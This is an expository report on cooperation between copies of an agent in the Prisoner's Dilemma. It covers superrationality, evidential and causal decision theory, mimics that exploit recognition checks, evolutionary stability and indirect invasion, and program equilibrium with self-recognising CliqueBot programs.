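# Cooperation between copies of an agent, and how mutants exploit it

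## Copies, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the rule "cooperate with copies"

In game theory, a copy (or clone) of an agent is another agent that runs the same decision procedure and so makes the same choice in the same situation. Copies that recognise each other can cooperate in games where the standard analysis predicts that each player will betray the other. Philosophers treat this as a puzzle about rational choice. Computer scientists study programs that inspect one another before they interact, and biologists study cells that help only neighbours carrying the same genetic marker.

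The simplest rule of this sort is the copy-conditional policy, under which an agent cooperates with any partner it judges to be a copy of itself and defects against all others. The agent therefore needs a recognition check, a test of whether its partner is a copy. This check is the weak point, because a modified variant may pass it without following the rule. The variant can then benefit from other agents' cooperation without cooperating itself.

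### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the donation game

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the one-shot form they play only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times. Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners in separate cells whom a prosecutor tempts to confess.

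The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines the game by four payoffs. If both players cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The payoffs can be any numbers that satisfy T > R > P > S.

A convenient special case is the donation game, in which cooperating costs the giver an amount c and brings the partner a larger amount b. With b = 3 and c = 1 an agent's payoffs are these:

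| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | R = b − c = 2 | S = −c = −1 |
| **Agent defects** | T = b = 3 | P = 0 |

Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it is better whatever the partner does. Each player can work this out from their own payoffs, without predicting what the partner will do. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. However, both players would do better if they both cooperated, earning 2 each instead of 0.

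The encyclopedia entry gives an example with the same payoff structure. Bill's cap is blue and Rose's is red, but each likes the other's colour better. Each can give their cap to the other or keep it. Giving it away benefits only the other person, so each does better by keeping theirs. But if both keep their caps, both end up worse off than if they had traded.

### When the partner is an exact copy

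Now suppose the partner is a replica that must do whatever the agent does. The payoffs are the same, but two of the four outcomes are impossible. To get 3, the agent would have to defect while its copy cooperated, and to get −1, it would have to cooperate while its copy defected. In the remaining outcomes both act alike, and the agent gets 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect.

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) extended this argument from physical replicas to any people who reason well. If reasoning alone settles the question, all rational thinkers must reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren who separately divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. Rational players in the same position must then all cooperate or all defect, so each can choose by asking which of these outcomes is better for them. Hofstadter called such players superrational. The definition is recursive: superrational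 players are rational, count on the others to be rational, count on the others to count on this, and so on.

Superrational players do no better by randomising than by always cooperating. If two of them each cooperate with the same probability p, their expected payoff in the donation game is 3p − p = 2p, which is highest when p is 1. Hofstadter reached the same result for a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the expected payoff is 1 + 3p − p².

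Hofstadter also tried the idea on twenty friends, with real money and those same payoffs. Each friend sent in one move, which counted against all nineteen others. Each would have received $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so defectors received $43 each and cooperators $15. Some friends cooperated for reasons unrelated to superrationality. One flipped a coin, and another did not want to appear in print as a defector.

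Scott Buresh, who defected, assumed that the others were thinking along the same lines. Buresh felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, so predicted that about a third of the group would cooperate, then calculated that defecting against such a group paid roughly three times as much as cooperating. Buresh used the similarity to predict the others' choices, but then chose as though their reasoning would not lead them to the same decision. The superrational argument may be sound for players who reason identically, but the experiment gives little reason to think that intelligent people will do so just because they face the same puzzle.

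### Evidential and causal decision theory

Even a perfect replica does not end the argument, because philosophers disagree about what the likeness is worth to the agent who has to choose. Evidential decision theory rates an act by how well things can be expected to go given that the agent performs it. Let q be the probability that the partner does the same as the agent. In the donation game the two acts are then worth:

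- cooperate: 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1
- defect: 3(1 − q) = 3 − 3q

Cooperation comes out ahead whenever q is above 2/3. For an exact copy q is 1, and the comparison is 2 against 0.

Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it would cause. The agent's move doesn't affect the partner's, so the theory uses the same probability p that the partner cooperates when evaluating either move. Cooperating is worth 3p − 1 and defecting is worth 3p, so defecting is better by exactly 1 for every value of p, even when the partner is a copy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperating with a psychological twin as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign that the twin will cooperate but doesn't cause the twin to do so.

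The same split appears in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would also take a second box, which visibly holds a thousand dollars. Taking both boxes yields a thousand dollars more whatever is in the closed box, but people who take only the closed box tend to get the million. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner is offered a thousand dollars and receives a million if and only if the other turns the thousand down. The other prisoner's choice therefore determines whether the million is paid, as the prediction does in Newcomb's problem. A good way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica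 of them in a replica of their situation and watch, and a fellow prisoner can serve as that replica, though usually a poor one.

Lewis worked out that the two theories lead to different choices when the partner's estimated reliability as a predictor, averaged over the agent's two options, exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With prizes of a thousand and a million, this threshold is 0.5005, barely better than chance. In the donation game, r is c/b, or 1/3, so the threshold is the 2/3 found above. The dispute therefore arises between any two people who are somewhat alike, not just exact copies, provided that the gain from cooperation is large enough compared with its cost.

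Lewis would defect no matter how alike the partners were or how certain they were of deciding alike, because he held that what each partner does has no effect on whether they are betrayed. Leslie (1991) found some of Lewis's own points overwhelming and remarked that Lewis did not yield to them. In Leslie's example, an agent has an exact double in another half of the universe. The agent can get a bird killed there by throwing a stone here, since the double cannot fail to throw one too. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and held that it is as good as true causation for getting things done. But causal theorists already grant that the double will act alike and deny that this gives the agent a reason to act, so Leslie's term identifies the disagreement more than it resolves it.

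The question remains unsettled, and the encyclopedia's entry on the Prisoner's Dilemma reports that both views still have committed defenders. Language models also differ. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), six of nine models always cooperated when told that their partner was 100% similar to them, while one defected at every level of similarity.

### What to do and what to submit

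All of this concerns an agent that is already in the game and asks what to do now. Someone who builds an agent, and must decide what policy to send into the game on their behalf, has a different question to answer. Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, set up their model in this way: two "principals" each submit a policy, the policies receive some information about each other, and only then do they move. (For one setting of its parameter, their Prisoner's Dilemma is the donation game above with 1 added to every payoff.)

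The dispute doesn't arise if we ask which agent a designer should submit. Suppose the other designer has submitted the copy-conditional policy with a check that never errs. If you submit the same policy, the agents recognise each other and you earn 2. If you submit an agent that always defects, it fails the check and you earn 0. If you submit one that always cooperates, it also fails the check, so the other agent defects and you earn −1. The copy-conditional policy is plainly the best choice. A causal decision theorist can agree without giving anything up, because you submit your agent before the check and the result depends on what you submit, so your choice causes the other agent to cooperate or defect.

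The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory describes a similar compromise for Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist may hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, since the disposition will cause a favourable prediction, but that actually taking one box is still irrational at the time of choosing.

That compromise also shows that the designer's solution works only if the policy binds the agent. If the running agent reasoned causally and could reconsider after passing the check, it would defect, and the result of the check would be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that players whose intentions are visible to others may do better with irrevocable "action protocols" than by following whatever intentions they have when they act.

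Cooperation is still not guaranteed when we treat the designers as the players, because two designers who both submit unconditional defectors are in equilibrium. Against an opponent that always defects, the copy-conditional policy and unconditional defection both earn 0, and any more generous policy earns less. Recognizing copies adds a cooperative equilibrium to the game but doesn't remove the one in which both defect.

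### Three parts, four kinds of mutant

A designer who writes down a copy-conditional policy specifies how to recognize a copy, how to treat partners that pass this check, and how to treat partners that fail it. Oesterheld and colleagues separate these parts in their notation, writing (C, θ, D) for a policy that cooperates when the measured difference between the two players' policies is at most a threshold θ and defects when it is greater. Each part can be changed independently, so a designer could also write (C, θ, C), which cooperates whatever the result of the check.

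In a large population where nearly every agent follows the copy-conditional policy, the agents that follow it are called residents. A mutant is a variant of a resident, changed by chance or by a designer. A mimic is a mutant that passes the check without following the whole policy. The part that was changed determines the mutant's payoff.

| Mutant | What changed | Mutant earns from a resident | Resident earns |
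|---|---|---|---|
| Defecting mimic | treatment of accepted partners | 3 | −1 |
| Mimic with its own policy towards outsiders | treatment of some rejected partners | 2 | 2 |
| Unconditional cooperator that passes | treatment of all rejected partners | 2 | 2 |
| Rejected cooperator | a feature that the check reads | 0 or −1 | 0 or 3 |

The defecting mimic is the obvious danger. It looks like a resident until it has to choose, then defects and keeps the 1 unit of payoff it would have given up by cooperating.

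A mimic that differs from residents only in how it treats outsiders is harder to notice, because it cooperates with residents as they do with each other. It might also cooperate with one foreign type that residents don't cooperate with. It then earns 2 where a resident earns 0 if those foreigners cooperate in return, but loses 1 if they defect. Until such foreigners appear, it earns exactly what a resident earns. A mutant that earns the same as residents as long as the population doesn't change is called a neutral variant. An unconditional cooperator that passes the check is also a neutral variant. It has lost the part of the policy that protects against defectors, but this doesn't show in its interactions with residents.

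The rejected cooperator is a mutant that the check wrongly excludes. It would treat residents exactly as they treat one another, but its mutation changed something the check covers, perhaps a line of code or a surface marking that doesn't affect behaviour. Residents therefore defect against it. It earns 0 if its own check also rejects them, and −1 if it still cooperates. When both reject, each misses out on the 2 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. A designer who tightens the check to keep out defecting mimics will usually exclude more of these harmless variants too.

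### Selection and evolutionary stability

A mutant's payoff affects its future share of the population if successful types become more common. In biology, successful types leave more offspring, and in a market or a tournament, people may copy whatever did well. Neither process requires the agents to reason. The usual model adds a baseline to every payoff to keep the numbers positive, then multiplies each type's share of the population by its payoff divided by the average payoff.

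If defecting mimics make up a fraction x of the population, a resident meets another resident with probability 1 − x. Residents accept everyone they meet, so a resident loses 1 in every encounter and gains 3 when the other player is also a resident. Its average payoff is 3(1 − x) − 1 = 2 − 3x. A mimic gains the same amount from residents but loses nothing, so it averages 3 − 3x. Because mimics do better by 1 at every value of x, they spread until no residents remain, and the average payoff falls from 2 to 0.

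Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare mutant can displace it by selection. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, defined this in two steps. Strategy I is stable if it earns more against I than any other strategy J does. If some J earns as much against I, then I must do better against J than J does against itself. The second step deals with mutants that are neutral at first. Their numbers may rise by luck, and selection then depends on how they fare when they begin to meet one another.

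Unconditional defection fails at that second step when the mutant is copy-conditional and has a perfect check. A lone copy-conditional agent among defectors rejects them all and earns 0, the same as the defectors. Once there are two, they earn 2 whenever they meet, and selection increases their share of the population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) illustrates the weakness of ordinary Nash equilibrium with a game of the same form, in which one strategy earns 2 against itself and every other pairing yields 1. Subtracting 1 from each payoff and doubling the result gives the contest between copy-conditional agents and defectors.

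With the same perfect check, the copy-conditional policy is stable once it is common. Residents defect against every mutant, so no mutant can earn more than 0 from them, while residents earn 2 from each other. This result requires the check to read the whole policy. If defecting mimics can always pass the check, the policy is no longer stable, because they earn 3 from residents. If the check only sometimes errs, the outcome depends on its error rate and on b and c.

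Unconditional cooperators that pass break the second step instead. They earn 2 against residents, residents earn 2 against them, and they earn 2 against one another, so selection favours neither type and their numbers drift randomly. If they come to exceed two-thirds of the population, even a defector that every resident recognises and rejects will average more than 2 and spread by exploiting them. A small but steady supply of such defectors counteracts the drift, though, because each encounter with one lowers an unconditional cooperator's payoff by 1 and leaves a resident's unchanged.

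## How much mistaken recognition the rule can bear

A recognition check passes a mutant with probability β, the false acceptance rate, and rejects a true copy with probability α, the false rejection rate. Cooperating with a partner that has passed can still look worthwhile to an agent when these rates are fairly high. In a population where mimics compete with residents, though, cooperation often breaks down at much lower rates. Unless the text names a source, the formulas below were derived for this report from the donation game's payoffs.

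### The agent's threshold

Suppose a partner has passed the check, and the agent thinks it is a copy with probability p and otherwise a defecting mimic. An evidential reasoner treats its own choice as a guide to what a copy will do. If it cooperates, a copy cooperates too and the agent earns b − c, while a mimic takes the benefit and leaves it with −c. On average that comes to

p(b − c) − (1 − p)c = pb − c.

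If an agent defects, a copy also defects and a mimic defects regardless, so the agent earns 0. Cooperation is better when **p > c/b**, where p is the share of accepted partners that are copies. With b = 3 and c = 1, more than one in three must be copies.

For the same payoffs, the earlier comparison of evidential and causal reasoning gave a threshold of 2/3. The thresholds differ because, in that comparison, a partner that failed to match the agent cooperated whenever the agent defected, which made defection look attractive. In this model, a non-copy's choice is independent of the agent's. The threshold stays at c/b even if non-copies cooperate with some fixed probability, because this adds the same amount to the expected payoffs of both of the agent's options.

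When Kundu and colleagues told language models how similar their partner was, most of those that did the calculation assumed that a partner who didn't match them would defect, though a few assumed it would do the opposite of what they did. In the standard game b is 2 and c is 1, which puts the point of indifference at 50% similarity. Raising b to 5 lowers it to 20%, and three of the five models tested on that version almost always cooperated once similarity passed a threshold somewhere between 10% and 30%.

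The value of p depends on who is in the population and how well the check sorts them. Let a fraction x of the population be defecting mimics and let agents meet at random. Of all the partners an agent meets, a fraction (1 − x)(1 − α) are copies that pass and a fraction xβ are mimics that pass. Bayes' rule then gives

p = (1 − x)(1 − α) / [(1 − x)(1 − α) + xβ].

If 10 of every 100 partners are mimics, and the check passes every copy and 60% of mimics, the agent accepts 90 copies and 6 mimics, so p is 90/96, or 0.94. If the check also rejected half the copies, p would fall to 45/51, or 0.88. When each agent runs its own check, a copy that the agent has accepted may have wrongly rejected the agent, so the condition tightens to p(1 − α) > c/b.

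A causal decision theorist who is already facing the partner will still defect, because defecting is better by c whatever p is. Kundu and colleagues offer their model of similarity as a description of how language models decide, and they too say that a causal theorist who sees the similarity as mere correlation will defect at any score.

The same theorist would look at the error rates differently when designing an agent to send into a population, because the agents already there keep their rules whatever the designer submits. The theorist would then compare how much a resident would earn among those agents with how much a mimic would earn. Selection depends on the same comparison.

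### When mimics spread

When a mimic meets a resident, the resident accepts it with probability β. The mimic then collects b and pays nothing, so it earns βb on average. When two residents meet, each receives b with probability 1 − α and pays c with probability 1 − α, which comes to (1 − α)(b − c) each. (This is true whether their mistakes coincide or not.) As long as mimics are rare, almost every partner is a resident, and a mimic spreads if βb is the larger amount:

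**β > (1 − α)(1 − c/b).**

With b = 3, c = 1 and no false rejections, the threshold is 2/3. A mimic gains 3 each time it passes as a copy, while a resident gains 2 from each interaction with a true copy, so a rare mimic does better than the residents only if it passes more than two-thirds of the time. The threshold rises to 0.9 if the benefit is ten times the cost and falls to 1/3 if it is only one and a half times the cost. A population can therefore manage with a less accurate check when the benefit of help is large relative to its cost.

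False rejections reduce this margin, because whether a mimic can invade depends on the ratio β/(1 − α). Suppose a designer tightens a check so that β falls from 0.6 to 0.5 but α rises from 0 to 0.3. Fewer mimics pass, but the ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.71, above the threshold of 2/3. A rare mimic can now invade, because the residents earn only 1.4 from one another instead of 2.

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) contains a condition of the same form. Gauthier argued that it is rational to become a "constrained maximizer", someone who keeps to a mutually beneficial plan with partners they expect to do the same. His agents are translucent, meaning others can partly see what they are disposed to do. Constraint is advantageous if constrained maximizers recognise one another often enough relative to how often they mistake an exploiter for one of themselves.

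Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined the argument to allow for accidental exploitation and examined what values the translucency parameters can take. Franssen still found the argument defective as a case for choosing constraint, because it arguably covers only a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The invasion condition has the same limitation as advice to a designer. It gives the better choice when the rest of the population keeps its rules, but those rules may change if the other designers are doing the same calculation.

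Once mimics are common, they also meet each other and earn nothing when they do. The average payoffs are:

- resident: (1 − x)(1 − α)(b − c) − xβc
- mimic: (1 − x)βb

Subtracting the resident's payoff from the mimic's gives the mimic's advantage:

(1 − x)[βb − (1 − α)(b − c)] + xβc.

The bracket is the invasion condition again. The last term is what residents lose by helping mimics, and it grows as mimics become more common. Mimics can therefore win in large numbers even where a single one would fail. If the bracket is negative, the two types draw level when the share of mimics is

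x* = [(1 − α)(b − c) − βb] / [(1 − α − β)(b − c)].

Mimics die out below this tipping point and take over above it. The table gives some values for b = 3, c = 1 and α = 0, where residents earn 2 from each other.

| β | Mimic earns from a resident | Tipping point x* | p at the tipping point | Share of mimics at which p falls to 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 | none | – | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
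| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.95 |

At β = 0.9, a single mimic invades. At 0.6, mimics win only if they make up more than a quarter of the population, and at 0.5, only if they make up more than half. A single mutant is unlikely to spread to a quarter of a large population while selection works against it. The tipping point matters more in practice where many mimics can arrive at once, for instance if one designer submits thousands of identical agents on the same day.

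### Why cooperating can look right while mimics are winning

If β = 0.6 and mimics make up exactly a quarter of the population, then of every 100 partners a resident meets, 75 are copies, all of which pass, and 25 are mimics, of which 15 pass. An accepted partner is therefore a copy with probability 75/90, or 0.83. An evidential reasoner needs a probability of only 0.33 to cooperate, so it does. But selection starts to favour mimics as soon as they exceed a quarter of the population.

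Both calculations are correct. A resident in this population averages 0.75 × 2 − 0.15 × 1 = 1.35. Under the evidential estimate, if the agent defected against accepted partners, all its copies would defect too and everyone would earn 0, so the agent compares 1.35 with 0. The residents' average payoff is above 0 exactly when p exceeds c/b, so the agent's threshold tests whether residents do better than they would if none of them cooperated.

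A mutation, by contrast, changes one individual and leaves its former copies as they were. They keep cooperating with the mutant whenever it passes, so it earns 0.75 × 0.6 × 3 = 1.35, the same as a resident. Selection depends on how the mutant's payoff compares with a resident's. An evidential reasoner justifies cooperating by the correlation between its choice and its copies' choices, which a mutant lacks.

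The residents' side of the invasion contest can also be written in terms of p. Residents do better than mimics when

p[1 − β/(1 − α)] > c/b.

The bracket is there because a mimic gets some of the residents' help anyway, so an agent that follows the rule gains only the extra help that a true copy receives. (Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to work out when natural selection favors helping relatives, has the same form, with relatedness in place of the left-hand factor.) At β = 0.6, the bracket is 0.4 and p has to exceed 0.83. When β is close to 0, the bracket is close to 1 and the agent's threshold is nearly the same as the population's.

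Monitoring p and ceasing to cooperate once it fell to 1/3 would not help residents much. With β = 0.6, p reaches 1/3 when mimics are 77% of the population, long after they have passed the tipping point. Stopping earlier, at p = 0.83, would remove the mimics' advantage, but only by reducing everyone's payoff to 0. Neither response shrinks the mimics' share, which would require a check that has a lower β or rejects fewer true copies.

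### Mimics that improve at passing

All these figures are based on a fixed β for the check, but β also depends on which mutants are trying to pass. An average over a sample of mutants can therefore greatly understate the risk.

Suppose 1% of a population are mimics. Of these, 95% pass one time in ten, and the remaining 5% pass nine times in ten. The average β is 0.14, well under the threshold of 2/3. If we add a baseline of 1 to every payoff, as in the usual model of selection, the poor mimics score 1.3, the residents 3 and the good mimics 3.7.

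After three generations the mimics have dropped from 1% of the population to about 0.17%, and the check seems to be working, but their average β has risen to 0.54 because most of the poor mimics have gone. By the fifteenth generation mimics are above 1% again, and nearly all of them are the kind that passes the check nine times in ten. This happened because the check removed the variants it could detect, not because any individual mimic changed.

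Someone who designs mimics can do the same thing faster by testing variants in private. If a random alteration passes with probability 0.05, and each variant always gets the same verdict, then twenty attempts give a 64% chance of finding one that passes and fifty give a 92% chance. The designer then submits that variant, whose β is 1. The threshold should therefore be compared with the β of the best mimic that mutation or deliberate search can reach. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use fabricated similarity signals to manipulate deployed agents, and caution against relying on signals that nobody can verify. Outsiders who learn a secret handshake can fake it too.

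Running the check several times works against mimics that pass by luck, but a mimic that carries the right feature will pass every run. Suppose a lucky mimic passes a single run with probability β = 0.9 and a copy fails one with probability α = 0.02. If a partner must pass five independent runs, the mimic gets through 59% of the time and the copy 90% of the time, a ratio of 0.65, just under 2/3.

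The false rejection rate can shift too. When each agent runs its own check, an agent that rejects a true copy saves c, and it still receives b if the copy has accepted it. A mutant that rejects more copies than residents do is therefore a mild form of defecting mimic. If it rejects a tenth of the copies it meets, it does better than residents when they accept it more than about 97% of the time (for b = 3, c = 1 and residents that never reject one another). It has to pass far more reliably than an outright defector does, but this may be easy because it differs much less from a resident. A series of such mutants could gradually reduce cooperation without any one of them looking like a defector.

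Simulations by Alexander Feigel and Alexandre Morozov point to a more robust form of cooperation. Populations in their model evolved high levels of cooperation and kept them when mutation introduced new defectors, according to Neuroscience News' *Rethinking the Prisoner's Dilemma*. The agents needed only to vary their willingness to cooperate from one opponent to another, but this requires them to recognise the same opponent consistently over multiple encounters. If residents never again cooperate with a partner that has betrayed them, even a perfect mimic that always defects gets only 3 in total from each resident. Two residents who meet n times earn 2n each, so the mimic is already behind at the second meeting. That protection disappears if the mimic can return under a new appearance, or if it knows which meeting will be the last and defects only then.

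### Neutral variants and indirect invasion

Defectors can also invade by exploiting unconditional cooperators that pass the check. The number of these cooperators drifts as long as α is 0 and no defectors are present.

Let y be the share of these unconditional cooperators, with residents making up the rest. A rare defector gets help from all of the first group and from a fraction β of the second, so its overall chance of acceptance is y + (1 − y)β. It spreads when this exceeds 1 − c/b, which means when

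y > (1 − c/b − β)/(1 − β).

For b = 3 and c = 1, this gives the two-thirds found earlier for a defector that every resident rejects. A defector that residents accept half the time needs only a third, and one they accept 60% of the time (β = 0.6) needs only a sixth. The population as a whole now accepts more defectors, although the residents' own check is no worse than before.

Drift of this kind does not appear in the standard equations, which assume an infinite population and keep the shares of equally successful types constant. Adami, Schossau and Hintze (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods*, simulated rock-paper-scissors in a finite population of 1,024 agents, starting with equal shares of the three moves. The equations predict that the population will swing from one move to the next forever. In the simulation, rock and paper died out by chance, leaving only scissors.

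A neutral mutant that begins as one agent among N has a probability of 1/(yN) of reaching a share y of the population before it dies out. In a population of 1,000 agents, about six in a thousand such mutants would reach a one-sixth share. That is unlikely for any one mutant, but a long-lived population produces many of them.

The idea that one mutant can serve as a stepping stone for another goes back at least to Boyd and Lorberbaum in 1987. Van Veelen formalized it in *Robustness against indirect invasions* (2012). A strategy is neutrally stable if no mutant can beat it while the mutant is rare, though some may do equally well. These neutral mutants can "open doors" to other mutants that do have an advantage. Van Veelen calls a neutrally stable strategy robust against indirect invasions if none of its neutral mutants do this.

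The best-studied example comes from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where agents respond to a partner's past moves instead of checking whether it is a copy. Tit-for-tat cooperates first, then repeats its partner's last move. *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes how a population of tit-for-tat players collapses. Unconditional cooperators spread by random drift, because the two strategies behave identically among cooperators. Once there are enough of them, unconditional defectors take over, although they could not have invaded tit-for-tat directly.

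Their payoffs are those of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with 1 added to each. After every round the game continues with probability 3/4, so it lasts four rounds on average. Leaving out the added 1, a defector gains 3 in total from tit-for-tat, all in the first round, and an average of 12 from an unconditional cooperator. Cooperators of both types earn an average of 8. A defector therefore earns more than they do when unconditional cooperators exceed 5/9 of the population. The formula for y gives the same answer with β = 0.25, since tit-for-tat is in effect a check that wrongly accepts a defector in one round out of four.

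To see how often this happens, García and van Veelen let strategies evolve without fixing a list of them in advance. Each strategy was a finite automaton, a set of internal states with a move for each state and rules for switching between states. A mutation could add or delete a state, or change a move or a switching rule, and the number of states had no upper limit. The populations cycled between cooperation and defection. Using the same method to analyse the transitions, García and van Veelen had found that indirect invasions made up more than 80% of them in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

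These cycles can also arise outside the simulations. In *In and out of equilibrium I*, García and van Veelen (2016) proved that when a repeated game of this sort is likely enough to continue, every equilibrium can be upset by a neutral mutant that drifts in and gives a second mutant an advantage. The result holds for very complex strategies as well as simple ones, so the 2018 paper concludes that cleverer agents would not escape the cycles. How much cooperation there is over time depends more on which mutations tend to arise.

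André (2023), in *Adaptive parsimony as an evolutionary solution to the equilibrium selection problem*, doubts that the mechanism matters much in nature. It depends on encounters between mutants, which are uncommon while mutants are rare. André concludes that this kind of selection is weak and can play a role only if all other forces are very weak.

The simulations seem to have given neutral variants long undisturbed periods in which to drift. With 512 agents and a mutation probability of 1 in 10,000, a new mutant appeared about once in twenty generations. By contrast, the mutation rate that Adami and colleagues give for the bacterium *E. coli* implies about 5,000 mutants per generation in a population of ten million. Any defectors among these mutants would exploit the unconditional cooperators and so limit their number. Indirect invasion is therefore a serious threat to small populations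 with few mutations, but a less certain threat to other populations.

André's own theory gives some reason to think that the collapse would be hard to reverse, since the ability to reciprocate is much easier to lose than to build. In García and van Veelen's account, cooperation returns by a similar path. A variant of tit-for-tat that defects in the first round is neutral among defectors too, so it can drift into their population, and then a strategy that opens with cooperation can invade. André argues that a conditional ability is too complex to arise unless selection favours it at each step. That would block this path, because the ability to reciprocate brings no advantage among defectors.

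A check that costs something to run makes the problem worse. Suppose residents pay an amount k per encounter for checking, and unconditional cooperators don't. The latter then save k each time, but they also help partners that a resident would have rejected. They have the advantage when

k > c[x(1 − β) + (1 − x)α],

where x is now the share of defectors. If there are no defectors and no false rejections, any cost at all is enough for selection to remove the check. With k = 0.01, c = 1, β = 0.6 and α = 0, defectors must make up at least 2.5% of the population to keep it in place. van Veelen and Garcia (2012), in *In and out of Equilibrium II*, studied evolution in repeated games with small complexity costs of this kind.

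Some false rejections make the check less likely to disappear, because a resident that mistakenly rejects a copy saves c, which an unconditional cooperator never does. At α = 0.05, this saves an average of 0.05 per encounter between cooperators, five times the payoff lost to checking in the example. However, false rejections also let in mimics at a lower β.

The theorem about repeated games concerns strategies that respond only to their partner's moves, so it does not cover agents that can inspect each other before playing. For these agents, the indirect route is open only if an unconditional cooperator passes the inspection. An unconditional cooperator will always pass a check of how it treats residents, because it treats them exactly as they treat each other. To catch it, the check must establish how it would treat an agent that fails.

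## Recognising a copy by identical source code

An agent's source code determines how it treats every partner, including those that fail its check. Comparing two agents' entire source code, character by character, therefore catches unconditional cooperators as well as defectors, without working out what either program would do.

### The program game

Most later work uses the setting from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004). Two players each write a program in an agreed language and submit it to a shared computer. Each program can read the other before it picks a move. In the paper's example, two programmers decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Both gain if both open it, but each would rather keep their own closed. The language has no loops, so programs always finish, and a player who submits a malformed program receives a heavy penalty.

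A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. The idea relies on the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. Tennenholtz traces this property of computers to John von Neumann.

The copy-conditional policy then takes two lines:

- If my partner's text is the same as mine, cooperate.
- Otherwise, defect.

R. P. McAfee described such a program in an unpublished 1984 paper, and Howard (1988) arrived at it independently in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Ariel Rubinstein presented it again in 1998, in a book on bounded rationality, and Tennenholtz did so in 2004. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, because it cooperates only with the clique of agents identical to itself.

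Howard imagined a tournament of masked players, who cannot tell one individual from another but can read each other's programs. Five always defect and five are CliqueBots, and each plays the other nine once. A player scores 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Each CliqueBot scores 2 against each of its four copies and 1 against each defector, for a total of 13 points, compared with 9 for each defector.

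### How a program can refer to its own text

To make the comparison, CliqueBot needs its own text. It can't simply include a full copy of itself, because that copy would have to include a further copy, and so on without end. Programmers get round this with a technique called quining, in which the program stores only half of its text and uses it twice. Here is a complete example in English:

> Defect unless your partner's text is the following words and then the same words in quotation marks: "Defect unless your partner's text is the following words and then the same words in quotation marks:"

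The quoted words match the unquoted half of the instruction exactly. The same words with quotation marks around them form the second half, so the instruction describes only its own text.

Howard did the same in BASIC. The first eighteen lines of the program are instructions, the next eighteen repeat those instructions as data, and the last line marks the end. The program first compares its data with the partner's instructions, then compares the same data, with the word DATA added in front, with the partner's data.

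Kleene's recursion theorem, a result in computability theory, guarantees that for any computable rule that takes two texts and returns a move, there is a program that applies the rule to its own text and its partner's. In *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Nakayama uses the theorem to prove that self-recognising programs exist, without writing one out.

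### Why two CliqueBots are in equilibrium

The proof is short. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, it runs as follows:

1. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player earns 2.
2. Suppose one player submits any other text instead. The opponent's CliqueBot finds the difference and defects.
3. Against a partner that defects, the new program earns at most 0, so the player loses by switching. The same holds for the other player.

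CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose source code is identical to its own, and those programs cooperate with it in return. A copy edited to defect no longer has identical code, so CliqueBot defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call such an agent unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates while its partner defects.

In this idealised setting the false acceptance rate β is 0, so CliqueBot is evolutionarily stable, as Nakayama also shows. Residents reject even unconditional cooperators, so there are no neutral variants that could spread by drift.

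CliqueBot can also be the best choice when you are unsure what the other player will submit. If they submit the same CliqueBot text with probability r, submitting it yourself gives an expected payoff of at least 2r, because CliqueBot earns 2 against its copy and at least 0 against any other program. Any other text earns at most 0 against CliqueBot and at most 3 against anything else, so its expected payoff is at most 3(1 − r). CliqueBot is therefore the best choice if r is above 3/5, whatever else the opponent might submit. If the opponent's only other possible submission is an unconditional defector, any r above 0 is enough.

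### Harmless edits and rival cliques

For two designers who have never spoken, r is close to 0. Howard and McAfee proposed the same solution, but Howard wrote it in BASIC and McAfee gave a formula in recursion theory. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* points out that the two programs would have defected against each other. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of independently written CliqueBots to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

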